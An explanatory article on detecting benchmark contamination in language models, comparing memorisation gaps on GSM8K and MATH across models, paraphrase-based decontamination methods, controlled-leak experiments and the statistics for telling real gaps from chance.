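The gap on the test split alone is a much better indicator. Aquila2-7B and Aquila2-34B have the two highest gaps among the 31 models, both in 5-gram accuracy (31.90% and 31.16%) and in perplexity (66.30% and 47.55%). The deliberate leak raised Mistral-7B's gaps on unseen GSM8K items to at most 12% in 5-gram accuracy and 22% in perplexity, so familiarity with the benchmark's style is unlikely to explain Aquila2's values.

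It is less clear why Aquila2 had memorised the training split even better than the leaked test split. One possible reason is that its training data repeated those problems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention adding academic datasets in the later phases of training, and several of these may have included GSM8K's training problems.

### MATH, where both splits seem to have leaked

MATH gives a different picture, especially for the larger Qwen models. The columns are the same as before.

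| Model | Training split (%) | Test split (%) | Difference, 5-gram (points) | Difference, perplexity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 61.33 / 41.21 | 37.80 / 33.14 | 20.48 | 72.44 |
| Aquila2-34B | 68.86 / 43.48 | 41.93 / 34.23 | 18.50 | 70.23 |
| Aquila2-7B | 47.54 / 33.51 | 32.10 / 27.52 | 15.24 | 158.76 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 47.31 / 33.40 | 39.88 / 32.12 | 9.94 | 9.79 |
| Qwen-7B | 58.09 / 38.97 | 53.01 / 37.79 | 4.20 | 17.60 |
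| Qwen-14B | 66.87 / 44.01 | 61.37 / 42.32 | 3.15 | 20.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.52 / 22.34 | 23.93 / 22.53 | 3.07 | −0.02 |
| Yi-34B | 36.90 / 34.11 | 36.81 / 35.06 | 2.81 | −0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.67 / 29.87 | 32.08 / 30.10 | −0.49 | −0.62 |

InternLM2 and Aquila2 again look like models that learned the training split. Their accuracy drops by 14 to 25 points when the training items change wording and by 5 to 8 points on the test items. Qwen-14B loses about 20 points on both:

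*δ(training) = (66.87 − 44.01) / 66.87 = 34.19%*

*δ(test) = (61.37 − 42.32) / 61.37 = 31.04%*

The difference between Qwen-14B's two gaps is only 3.15 points, almost the same as Llama-3-8B's 3.07. Yet rewording the test items lowered Qwen-14B's score by 19 points and Llama-3-8B's by 1.4. Subtracting one gap from the other cancels most of the evidence here, so anyone using the test has to look at both gaps before the difference between them.

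There is strong evidence that Qwen-14B had seen much of the MATH test split, with its worked solutions. Its perplexity on the original test solutions was 1.44, close to the minimum of 1, and rose by 70% to 2.45 on the reworded copies. Its gap in 5-gram accuracy was 31%. Learning only MATH's style probably does not explain gaps this large. In the deliberate leak, Mistral-7B was trained on some MATH items, and its gaps on unseen ones were about 15% in perplexity and 8% to 11% in 5-gram accuracy. Qwen-7B shows the same pattern as Qwen-14B. Later tests of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, a selection from the test split, also suggest that it had seen test items.

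Rewording raised Qwen-14B's perplexity by 90% on the training split and 70% on the test split. This 20-point difference would attract attention, but it would suggest that the leak was mainly of the training split. Most of the difference comes from dividing by the original scores, which were 1.26 for the training split and 1.44 for the test split. The absolute increases were similar, at 1.14 and 1.01. When a model predicts both splits nearly perfectly, a small difference between the original scores has a large effect on the percentages.

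MATH's test items could have entered Alibaba's training data through copies of the dataset on web pages. Bai and colleagues describe removing overlaps with test sets from the instruction data, but do not describe a similar step for ordinary web text. Alibaba did not publish the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

ChatGLM3-6B, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, shows a milder case of similar gaps on both splits of GSM8K. It lost 7.3 points on the training split and 6.6 on the test split. The percentage gaps are 22.73% and 21.16%, about twice the gap that style alone produced for Mistral-7B. Both splits may have leaked, or the model may have trained on a lot of other text in GSM8K's format, and the survey's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

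### Single items that a model can complete

When both the training and test splits may have leaked, it helps to count the items for which a model continued all five 5-grams correctly. Qwen-1.8B, the smallest Qwen model in the survey, did this for 223 of the 3,000 GSM8K training items, 67 MATH training items and 25 MATH test items.

Qwen-1.8B completed 25 MATH test items and Yi-34B completed none, although their overall 5-gram accuracy on the test split was similar, at 39.88% and 36.81%. Guessing from predictable phrasing therefore does not seem to explain the 25 completions, and at least some of MATH's test items were probably in Qwen-1.8B's training data.

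Qwen-1.8B completed none of the 1,319 items in GSM8K's test split, though about 98 would be expected if that split had leaked as thoroughly as the training split. However, rewording the items still lowered the model's score by 11.5 points, the largest drop on that split of any model in the survey. Its training data may have included some of the test items in another format or less often than the training items.

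Counting items with at least four of the five 5-grams correct shows the leak much better than counting only perfect items. Qwen-14B got all five right on just 8 MATH test items, but it got four right on another 1,319. (GSM8K's test split is the same size by coincidence.) If its errors had fallen at random, far more than eight items would have been perfect. One of the starting points probably comes so early in the question that the text before it is too short to identify the item, even for a model that has memorised it. Qwen-14B got at least four right on 44% of the MATH test items, and Yi-34B did so on 5.5%.

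### How a change of format hides a leak

Aquila2-34B completed none of the 1,319 GSM8K test items, although BAAI had confirmed that all of them were in its training data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to formatting, because Aquila2-34B wrote "The answer is" where the four hash signs should come, and a single wrong continuation stops an item from counting as completed.

More lenient matching by edit distance or ROUGE-L did not help. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Using it raised Qwen-1.8B's count on the MATH test split from 25 to 51, but Aquila2-34B's count on the GSM8K test split stayed at zero because "The answer is" shares no text with a row of hash signs.

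Similarly, ChatGLM2-6B, an earlier Zhipu AI model, often wrote "Answer:" near the end of a GSM8K solution, followed by the LaTeX box command that MATH uses to mark its answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that it learned a reformatted or reworded version of GSM8K. It ranks ninth of the 31 models by the difference in 5-gram accuracy, but fifth by perplexity, which is less sensitive to format.

A high item count is therefore hard to explain without a leak, but a count of zero is possible even if the entire test split leaked.

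### Predicting the text is not solving the problem

The survey did not measure how many problems the models solved, so these gaps alone do not show that scores were inflated. Qwen-1.8B was better than Qwen-14B at reproducing the solutions in the original test items, predicting 38.65% of the 5-grams correctly compared with 25.64%. But it solved far fewer of GSM8K's problems. Bai and colleagues report 21.2% for Qwen-1.8B and 61.3% for Qwen-14B.

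The same is true of MATH. Qwen-7B correctly continued 53% of the 5-grams in the test items but solved only 11.6% of the problems. The model gets more help in the n-gram test, where it has the true text up to each starting point, often including most of the worked solution, and has to add five tokens. To solve a problem, it has to write the whole solution from the question alone, and one early mistake can lead to the wrong answer. The leak can't have added more than 11.6 points to Qwen-7B's MATH score, because that was the entire score.

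For some models there is separate evidence that scores were inflated. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's accuracy on a benchmark with the accuracy expected from its results elsewhere. InternLM2-7B solved 62% of GSM8K, about 19 points more than expected from its results on a comparison benchmark for the same skill, and the lower end of the 95% confidence range for this excess was 8 points. The model also has one of the largest text-prediction gaps in the survey, so the two methods give consistent results for it. But training on GSM8K's training split could produce the same excess, so the excess does not show that the test split leaked.

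### Disclosure and later use

Xu and colleagues wanted developers to settle such questions by publishing what they had done. They proposed that every new model come with a form called the Benchmark Transparency Card, even if the developer keeps the training data secret. The first part covers basic facts such as the model's maker, its release date and the period its training data spans. In the second, the developer states for each benchmark whether it trained on the training, validation or test set, how many samples it used, whether it paraphrased or reformatted them, and whether it used the benchmark to choose training settings. The third covers how the developer measured the published scores.

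A completed card for Qwen would have shown whether Alibaba knowingly used GSM8K's training split, and one for ChatGLM2 would have shown whether someone had converted the problems into another format. BAAI could not have disclosed the Aquila2 leak on a card until it had discovered the leak itself.

Some developers have since released more information. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) notes that Alibaba published figures for its later Qwen2 models after the paper's authors asked for them. For eight test sets, including GSM8K and MATH, Alibaba removed every test item that shared a run of 13 tokens with the training data and recalculated the scores on the rest. Such figures help reveal verbatim leaks of the test split, but they do not cover the training split and can miss reworded items.

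Xu and colleagues later added results for a few newer models to the project's website. Yi-34B had almost no difference between the splits on MATH, at 2.81 points for 5-grams and −0.60 for perplexity. Its successor, Yi1.5-34B, is at 20.55 and 54.17, which suggests that 01.AI added MATH's training problems to the training data between the two versions. For Qwen1.5-14B, the 5-gram difference on MATH is 5.06. A value like that can occur even when both splits have leaked, as with Qwen-14B, and the website does not list the separate gaps that would reveal such a leak.

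The update log in Xu and colleagues' code repository ends on 20 May 2024. The repository and the website still cite the paper as a preprint, and neither lists any model from 2025 or 2026. Hou and colleagues included a 2026 model, Google's small Gemma-4-E2B, in their experiments with a paraphrased GSM8K, but they leaked the questions into it themselves and did not investigate what Google had trained it on.

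Other people have used parts of the code. In *FLAG*, a public discussion thread on Hugging Face, a user accused the developer of Homer-v0.5, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, of training on MATH's test split. The user had measured 5-gram accuracy on the original test items and found 38.8% for Homer, against 37.5% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is weak evidence for the accusation because the user did not run the reworded copies. Without them, the 1.3-point difference could come from memorised items or from more training on MATH-style text.

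The developer doubted that the tool was reasonable but searched the training data. One source, the public collection OpenMathInstruct-2, contained problems very close to MATH test items. For example, a test problem asks for the minimum of *ab* + *ac* + *bc* when *a*² + *b*² + *c*² = 1, and the collection has the same problem with 9 in place of 1. The developer estimated that there could be hundreds or thousands of such pairs and promised to clean the data. Hugging Face's staff flagged the model on their leaderboard. They said they had been experimenting with ways to detect contamination but had not yet found one that was "systematically reliable".

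## How many answers a model loses when the questions are reworded

Leaderboards rank models by how many problems they solve, but the survey of 31 models did not measure this. Other researchers have reworded benchmark questions and counted how many correct answers a model then loses. Two early methods, Clean-Eval and Inference-Time Decontamination, aimed to reword a leaked benchmark so that a contaminated model would score what it would have scored without the leak. Both teams tested their methods with controlled leaks, so readers can check how much of the score inflation the rewording removed.

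### Clean-Eval

*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) uses text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to reword questions. The model paraphrases each question in three ways, then translates the results into other languages and back into English, which often replaces words with synonyms. It then checks whether each candidate is equivalent to the original. The procedure picks the passing candidate with the lowest score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. If a candidate fails the check, the original question stays in the set, so some of the "reworded" questions may be unchanged.

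Choosing the least similar candidate breaks up memorised wording, but it also favours candidates whose meaning has changed. The equivalence check catches some of these. On sentences from film reviews, text-davinci-003 scored 78% with the check and 56% without it, presumably because some of the unchecked rewrites no longer expressed the original opinion.

The team tried the method on about 300 items from each of 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K. In the main GSM8K experiment, they simulated a leak without any training by putting a test question in the prompt as an example. They then asked text-davinci-003 the same question and told it to return only the final number. The model got 12.33% right with an unrelated example in the prompt, 64.33% when the example was the question itself, and 50.67% when the example was the original question and the model was asked a reworded version. Rewording removed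 about 14 of the 52 points that the leak had added, or about a quarter.

This experiment probably understates the effect of rewording, because a model with the original question in its prompt can look back and match the numbers, which is easier than recalling a question from training.

On some other benchmarks, rewording pushed scores below the clean level. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the model scored 94% with the leak, 62% after rewording and 74% with no leak. Blocking recall should not push a score below the clean level, so the reworded sentences were probably harder or had changed meaning. A fall in accuracy after rewording therefore means little without a clean model's score for comparison.

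### Rewriting only the questions a model seems to know

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Decontamination*, rewrite questions separately for each model they test. Their first step is to guess which questions the model has seen. Unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that a model finds very unlikely, and training on the text removes most of these surprises. The detector therefore looks only at the least likely tokens in a question *X* and averages their probabilities:

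*score(X) = (1/K) × Σ p(xᵢ), summed over the K least likely tokens*

The team set *K* to 20. A question counts as leaked if its score is above a threshold. For GSM8K, the threshold was 0.56 for Llama 2, 0.32 for Mistral and 0.47 for Phi-3. The team found these values by training each model on half of a rewritten test set and choosing the threshold that best separated that half from the other.

In the second step, GPT-4 rewrites the flagged questions. For GSM8K, it changes the setting as well as the wording but has to keep the numbers, the calculations and the final answer. For example, a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre becomes one about a pizza recipe with 2 cups of flour and half as much water. The detector then checks the new version. If the detector flags it again, GPT-4 writes another version, up to three in all.

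One of the team's own examples shows how this can go wrong. In the original question, Wendi feeds each of her 20 chickens three cups of feed a day. They get 15 cups in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, which leaves 60 − 15 − 25 = 20 cups for the last meal. In the first rewrite, Carla prepares 3 litres of food a day for her butterflies, which eat 15 litres in the morning. The question contradicts itself because the word "each" is missing. The second and third rewrites, about parrots and parakeets, also omit it.

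These rewrites keep all the original numbers, and the answer in the key is still 20. A model that remembers the original calculation may therefore score better on them than one that reads the new question carefully. Zhu and colleagues checked rewrites by hand and found a changed answer in 3.9% of the GSM8K samples and simpler phrasing in up to 8%. They give no figure for contradictions like these.

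They also checked the difficulty by giving both versions to Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, before any leak. It got 12.6% of the original GSM8K questions right and 13.3% of the rewritten ones. The similar scores are reassuring, but the model had so few correct answers to lose that the check gives little evidence about whether a strong model would find the rewrites harder.

### What a 22.9% reduction means

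For the controlled leak, the team split each benchmark into two halves on which Llama 2 was equally accurate, then trained the model on one half. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they had GPT-4 reword a sample of 850 of the leaked questions, changing only the phrasing of the questions and options.

| Model and questions | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | 12.6 | 45.7 |
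| After the leak, leaked questions in the original wording | 40.1 | 87.5 |
| After the leak, flagged questions rewritten | 30.9 | 70.9 |
| After the leak, all leaked questions rewritten | 28.8 | 61.3 |
| After the leak, questions from the other half | 18.6 | 53.6 |

Zhu and colleagues report that their method "reduces inflated accuracy by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU". These are relative changes. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 40.1% to 30.9%, a drop of 9.2 points, or 22.9% of the original score. On MMLU, it fell by 16.6 points.

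Estimating the share of the inflation that the method removed requires the score the model would have had without seeing these particular questions, so neither percentage measures that share. The model's 12.6% score from before the leak is too low to use, because training on half of GSM8K also taught the model to write out its reasoning in the way such problems need. Its 18.6% score on the other half includes that benefit and is the fairer comparison.

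By this standard, the leak inflated the GSM8K score by 21.5 points. Rewriting the flagged questions removed 43% of that inflation and left 12.3 points. On MMLU, it removed 49% and left 17.3 points. The 30.9% on GSM8K after rewriting is still well above 18.6%, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a return to normal.

Part of the shortfall comes from the detector. It flagged only 62.7% of the leaked GSM8K questions, although the model had trained on all of them. On MMLU it flagged 79.4% of the leaked questions, but also 29.8% of the others. (Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama 2 had already seen some of MMLU.)

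Rewriting every leaked GSM8K question, as a perfect detector would make possible, did not remove the whole effect of the leak. The model still scored 28.8% on the rewritten questions, about 10 points above its score on the half that had not leaked. With roughly 660 questions in each half, that difference is too large to be chance. The paraphrase gap was 11 points, but the leak had raised the score by about 21 points, so around half of the gain carried over to versions with a new setting and new wording. This is probably because the numbers and the order of the calculations had not changed, and the model had learned those too.

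### Phi-3 and Mistral as released

The team then tested two models whose training data they did not know. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 79.8% on GSM8K, 75.6% with only the flagged questions rewritten and 73.0% with every question rewritten. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 41.7%, 41.4% and 39.7%.

The middle figures are not comparable between models, because the detector flagged 52.8% of the questions for Phi-3-mini but only one of 1,319 (0.1%) for Mistral. Mistral's test was therefore almost unchanged, and its 0.3-point drop, about four questions, is more than rewriting one question could cause. With every question rewritten, Phi-3-mini lost 6.8 points and Mistral lost 2.0. This is consistent with Phi-3-mini having memorised more of GSM8K, and Mistral also showed almost no gap in Xu and colleagues' text-prediction test. But there is no copy of Phi-3-mini known not to have been trained on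 the questions, so we can't tell how many points it would have lost without memorisation.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, made such copies available for a different set of models. They chose ten with 3 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), kept only models that passed three contamination tests, and then trained them on the benchmarks. In the mild version, each model trained once on the questions, mixed with 20,000 other examples. In the intensive version, it trained three times on the benchmark alone.

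They compared results question by question. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, in both wordings. *Resistance* is the share of reworded questions on which the result stays the same after the leak. For GSM8K they found:

| Version of GSM8K | Fidelity | Resistance, mild leak | Resistance, intensive leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.737 |
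| Clean-Eval | 0.831 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| Inference-Time Decontamination | 0.811 | 0.768 | 0.771 |

The mild leak changed 25% of results on the original questions and 23% to 24% on the reworded ones. Far fewer results should have changed on the reworded questions if rewording had blocked most of the benefit of the leak, so these rewordings seem to have given little protection. The figures do not mean that a quarter of the answers were memorised, because some of the changes come from general learning during the extra training, which no rewording could block. One reservation is that Sun and colleagues rebuilt Inference-Time Decontamination from simpler edits, such as adding a relevant scenario and replacing words with synonyms, and applied it to the whole benchmark.

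Even clean models changed their result on 17% to 19% of the reworded questions. Many of these changes cancel out in the average, but the rest could easily account for part of Phi-3-mini's 6.8-point gap.

### How many copies of MATH it takes

Llama 2 could already solve some problems before its leak. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so that they could control all the training data. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, compared with Llama 2's seven billion. The researchers mixed educational web pages with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test split, including the worked solutions. They kept the total amount of text the same for each model size, so more copies meant fewer web pages.

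With up to 10 copies of the test split in the training data, accuracy stayed close to that of the clean models, which solved almost nothing. At around 100 copies, it jumped towards 100%. The test split is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest model's. A few copies on the web would be a much smaller share of a commercial model's training data.

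When the team reworded the problems but kept the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.04%, even for models trained on 316 copies, so the paraphrase gap was nearly the whole original score. These models are ideal for the test because they could answer only from memory. Llama 2 kept about half of its advantage on reworded GSM8K questions, perhaps because it could do enough arithmetic to reuse a calculation it had learned in another setting.

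Text prediction was much more sensitive to the leak than accuracy. The team measured the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and fitted a curve to show how it falls with the amount of computation *C* used in training:

*loss = E + C₀ × C^(−α)*

*E* is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. For MATH's test solutions, the estimate was 3.594 without a leak (a perplexity of about 36) and 0.035 with 316 copies (a perplexity barely above the minimum of 1). Almost every model trained on even one copy had a loss below the clean models' limit of 3.594. The exact limit is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates from very small models, but one copy clearly improved text prediction, while the models needed around 100 copies to give many more correct answers. This may help explain why Qwen-7B could predict so much of MATH's test text but solve so few of the problems.

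### What later training and sampling do to a leak

Developers rarely stop training a model soon after it processes a leaked benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues extended training to as much as 16 times the standard length, using new web text. This lowered the loss on MATH for uncontaminated models. It raised the loss for heavily contaminated models because the leaked text became a smaller share of their training data.

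Fine-tuning on MATH's training split lowered the loss on the test split for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10, and raised it above that. The same fine-tuning usually improved the heavily contaminated models' predictions on problems with changed numbers, so they were still learning something. But they were also forgetting the test solutions, and at this size the forgetting had a larger effect on the test loss. A benchmark score may therefore drop after fine-tuning because a model has lost some memorised answers, even if it has not become worse at mathematics.

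Accuracy also depends on how testers sample a model's answers. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next token. Raising the temperature to 1 roughly halved accuracy for models trained on up to 10 copies of the questions, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on many more.

The reason is that reciting a solution is like matching a very long n-gram. At a probability of 0.99 per token, a 100-token solution comes out intact 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, the tokens become easier as the solution goes on, because the model has more text to continue from. The team found that the loss at token *t* is approximately

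*loss(t) = E + A × t^(−α)*

where *E*, *A* and *α* depend on the model and the number of copies. (*E* is again a lower limit, this time for tokens late in the solution.) Adding up these losses gives the probability of reciting all *T* tokens:

*P(T) ≈ exp( −E(T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1) )*

If *E* is clearly above zero, the probability of reciting a solution falls exponentially with its length, so the model has almost no chance of reciting a long one. If *E* is close to zero, the result depends on *α*. When *α* is 1 or less, the probability falls more slowly but still approaches zero. When *α* is above 1, the model's uncertainty shrinks so quickly that the probability levels off at exp(−*A* / (*α* − 1)), and the model can recite a solution of any length. The team treats a higher temperature as dividing *α*, so raising the temperature can make a model that recites reliably fail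 almost every time.

If a higher sampling temperature mainly hurts recall of memorised answers, it lowers the score on the original questions more than on the reworded ones, which shrinks the gap between them. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different gaps just because one sampled at temperature 0 and the other at 1.

Scoring errors can also distort the gap if they affect one version of the questions more than the other. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong because it removed the box around the answer before trying to extract it.

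All these results come from models far too small to do competition mathematics. A large model may need more or fewer copies, and it would mix recall with problem-solving.

### Gaps in models from 2025

Researchers have measured accuracy gaps for newer models, usually to study sensitivity to wording rather than contamination. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 989 questions from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The team dropped paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, then used GPT-4.1-mini and a separate language model to remove any that had changed meaning. The 13 models always chose the most likely next token when answering.

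The table lists the models released in 2025, plus Llama-3-8B from 2024 for comparison. The number before the slash is accuracy on the original questions, and the number after it is average accuracy across wordings.

| Model | GSM8K (%), 989 questions | Gap (points) | MATH-500 (%), 152 questions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0 / 89.7 | 4.3 | 94.4 / 90.5 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.9 / 89.6 | 5.3 | 95.9 / 91.5 | 4.4 |
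| Qwen3-32B | 94.2 / 88.9 | 5.4 | 92.5 / 87.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.6 / 89.0 | 5.6 | 94.4 / 89.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.2 / 87.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 / 82.3 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 / 85.6 | 5.2 | 90.5 / 87.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.1 / 77.4 | 5.7 | 80.7 / 73.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.7 / 58.3 | 4.4 | 58.9 / 55.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.8 / 71.4 | 6.4 | 30.0 / 26.6 | 3.4 |

By the team's formula, the average includes the original wording as well as the paraphrases, so the true gaps should be slightly larger.

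A cause common to all the models, such as faults in some of the paraphrases, seems more likely than memorisation to explain these gaps. All 13 models lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K, although they came from three developers and must have seen different amounts of the benchmark. Llama-3-8B lost the most, yet Xu and colleagues had found no sign that its base version had memorised GSM8K's text. People who checked about 1,250 pairs of questions agreed that the two versions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If a few per cent of the paraphrases change the question, even a perfect model will lose about that many points.

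The team also took each model's most common answer across all the wordings of a question. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K this gave 93.6%, almost the same as the 94.0% on the original questions. So on most of the questions where it made mistakes, GPT-4.1 failed on a minority of the wordings. A model that depended on remembering the original should fail on most of the paraphrases, so taking its most common answer would not restore its score. This method can also correct ordinary slips, so it is not a clean test, but the result fits poorly with memorisation as the main cause.

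The size of the drop also depends on which model paraphrases the questions. In *RoParQ* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.7% of a set of multiple-choice maths questions correctly in the original wording. Its score fell by 1.5 points, to 58.2%, on paraphrases by Anthropic's Claude and by 5.9 points, to 53.8%, on paraphrases by Google's Gemini.

Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, tested stronger models on a smaller set. They took 65 of the harder MATH problems and had Claude and Gemini models write four new versions of each, with different names, settings and variable letters but the same numbers and answers. They read the new versions and corrected them where necessary.

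| Model | Original (%), 65 problems | Reworded (%), 260 versions | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.46 | 96.92 | 1.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.46 | 96.92 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus | 93.85 | 93.44 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.34 | 92.69 | 2.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.84 | 85.77 | 8.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.08 | 44.22 | −12.14 |

Each of the 65 problems counts for 1.54 points, so the gaps for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are one problem each. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's gap of 8 points is about five problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did 12 points better on the reworded versions. Memorisation would not explain that gain, which suggests that some of the rewrites were easier or that scores can swing widely on a sample this small.

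### Why scores near 100% leave little room for a gap

A small gap in a strong model is hard to interpret even with a large sample. Suppose that a model can work out a share *s* of the problems for itself. Suppose too that it has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the original questions and cannot recall them from the reworded versions. If it is as likely to have memorised the problems it can solve as the ones it can't, then

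*accuracy on the original questions = s + m(1 − s)*

*accuracy on the reworded questions = s*

*gap = m(1 − s)*

Memorisation raises a model's score only on problems it would otherwise get wrong. If a model has memorised half of the answers, the gap is 40 points when it can solve 20% of the problems, 20 points at 60%, 5 points at 90% and 1 point at 98%. The controlled leaks produced large gaps partly because the models in them were weak.

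GPT-5 solved 96.92% of the reworded MATH problems, so even if it had memorised every original answer, the gap could have been at most 3.08 points, or two problems out of 65. The observed gap of one problem would give *m* = 1.54 / 3.08 = 50%, but one more or one fewer correct answer on the original problems would change that to 100% or 0%, so the result can't be used to decide whether GPT-5 had memorised the problems.

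*Magenta* (2026) reports results on the 30 problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, in their original wording and as paraphrased by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On the paraphrased problems, K2-Horizon-7B's score fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a loss of three problems, and the much larger K2-Horizon-375B's fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one. With Magenta, the researchers' system for checking a model's reasoning with the proof checker Lean, each model solved all 30 problems in both wordings. The researchers consider the absence of a gap necessary but not sufficient evidence against contamination, and say that changing the numbers in the problems would be a stronger test.

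## Telling a real gap from chance

Chance could explain a gap of a few points, depending on how many individual answers changed between the two wordings. Average scores do not show how many changed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model answers all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test split in both wordings. It gets 1,055 right (80.0%) in the original wording and 1,015 right (77.0%) in the reworded version. Sorting the questions by both results gives four groups:

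| | Right when reworded | Wrong when reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 955 | 100 |
| Wrong in the original | 60 | 204 |

The model lost 100 correct answers and gained 60. The other 1,159 results stayed the same, so they say nothing about the direction of the effect. If rewording makes no difference on average, each of the 160 changed results is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, a standard test for yes-or-no results that come in pairs, measures how far the split is from even:

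*χ² = (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (100 − 60)² / 160 = 10*

The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if only chance is at work. Here it is about 0.002. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which in this test means a statistic above 3.84.

Now suppose that the model again lost 100 answers but gained 87. The gap is one point, the statistic is 13²/187 = 0.90, and p is about 0.34, so chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. A list of 100 questions that a model solves only in the original wording is therefore weak evidence of memorisation until we know how many it solves only in the new wording.

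The size of the gap is not enough to rule out chance either. With 240 losses and 200 gains, the gap would again be 40 questions, but the statistic would be only 3.6 and p would be 0.06.

There may be a real gap even when the result is not significant. With 100 losses and 87 gains, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to 3.0 points, so the real gap could still be nearly three points. With 100 losses and 60 gains, the interval runs from 1.2 to 4.9 points, which excludes zero.

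The formula can rule out chance in some published cases even without the individual results. Phi-3-mini lost 6.8 points when Zhu and colleagues had every GSM8K question rewritten, a net loss of about 90 questions. Even if all 1,319 results had changed, the statistic would be 90²/1,319 = 6.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Mistral-7B had a net loss of about 26 questions, which is significant only if no more than 176 results changed. In tests by Sun and colleagues, clean models' results changed on at least 17% of reworded GSM8K questions. At that rate, about 224 of Mistral's results would have changed, so its loss could easily be luck.

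Newer models also show drops of similar size with different p-values. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports accuracy on rewritten GSM8K questions, using a different significance test, the Wilcoxon test. Accuracy fell by 1.40% for Llama 4 Scout (p = 0.035), 1.35% for Llama 4 Maverick (p = 0.014) and 1.09% for Grok 3 (p = 0.17). The rewriting changed the questions' meaning as well as their wording, so these drops don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

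The choice of formula matters on small sets. K2-Horizon-7B solved three fewer of 30 competition problems after rewording. If it lost three and gained none, the simple formula above gives p = 0.08. An exact version of McNemar's test, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives p = 0.25. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version was too cautious, as its false-positive rate stayed below 4% when it should have been near 5%. The simple formula's rate sometimes exceeded 5% but never 5.4%.

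A recommended compromise, the mid-p test, subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For K2-Horizon-7B, it gives a p-value of 0.125. A model that gains no answers has to lose at least five for the result to be significant.

All these versions test only whether losses and gains are equally likely, so faulty or harder rewordings can make a result significant without any memorisation.

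### Why the same questions must be compared in pairs

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses an exam analogy to explain the value of pairing. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, the ten-point difference is stronger evidence that the second model is better. Likewise, a researcher who tested the original wording on one half of GSM8K and the rewording on the other half could not tell whether a gap came from the wording or from a difference between the halves.

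Pairing has to be part of the calculation too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two wordings:

*SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)*

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and *r* is the correlation between results on the same question. In the example with 100 losses and 60 gains, the standard errors are 1.10 and 1.16 points, and *r* is 0.64 because questions that are hard in one wording are mostly hard in the other. The standard error of the gap is therefore 0.96 points. Someone with only the two published scores would have to leave out the last term, which gives a standard error of 1.60 points and a p-value of 0.06, so a clear result would look doubtful.

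Some noise remains even with pairing. A model that samples its answers can solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next, so some of the 160 changes might have happened without any rewording. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Wang estimates that for a typical pair of models on HumanEval (164 programming problems), a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

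Setting the temperature to zero stops the answers from varying, but Miller advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question. It is also a problem when testing for memorisation, because temperature affects recited answers more than calculated ones.

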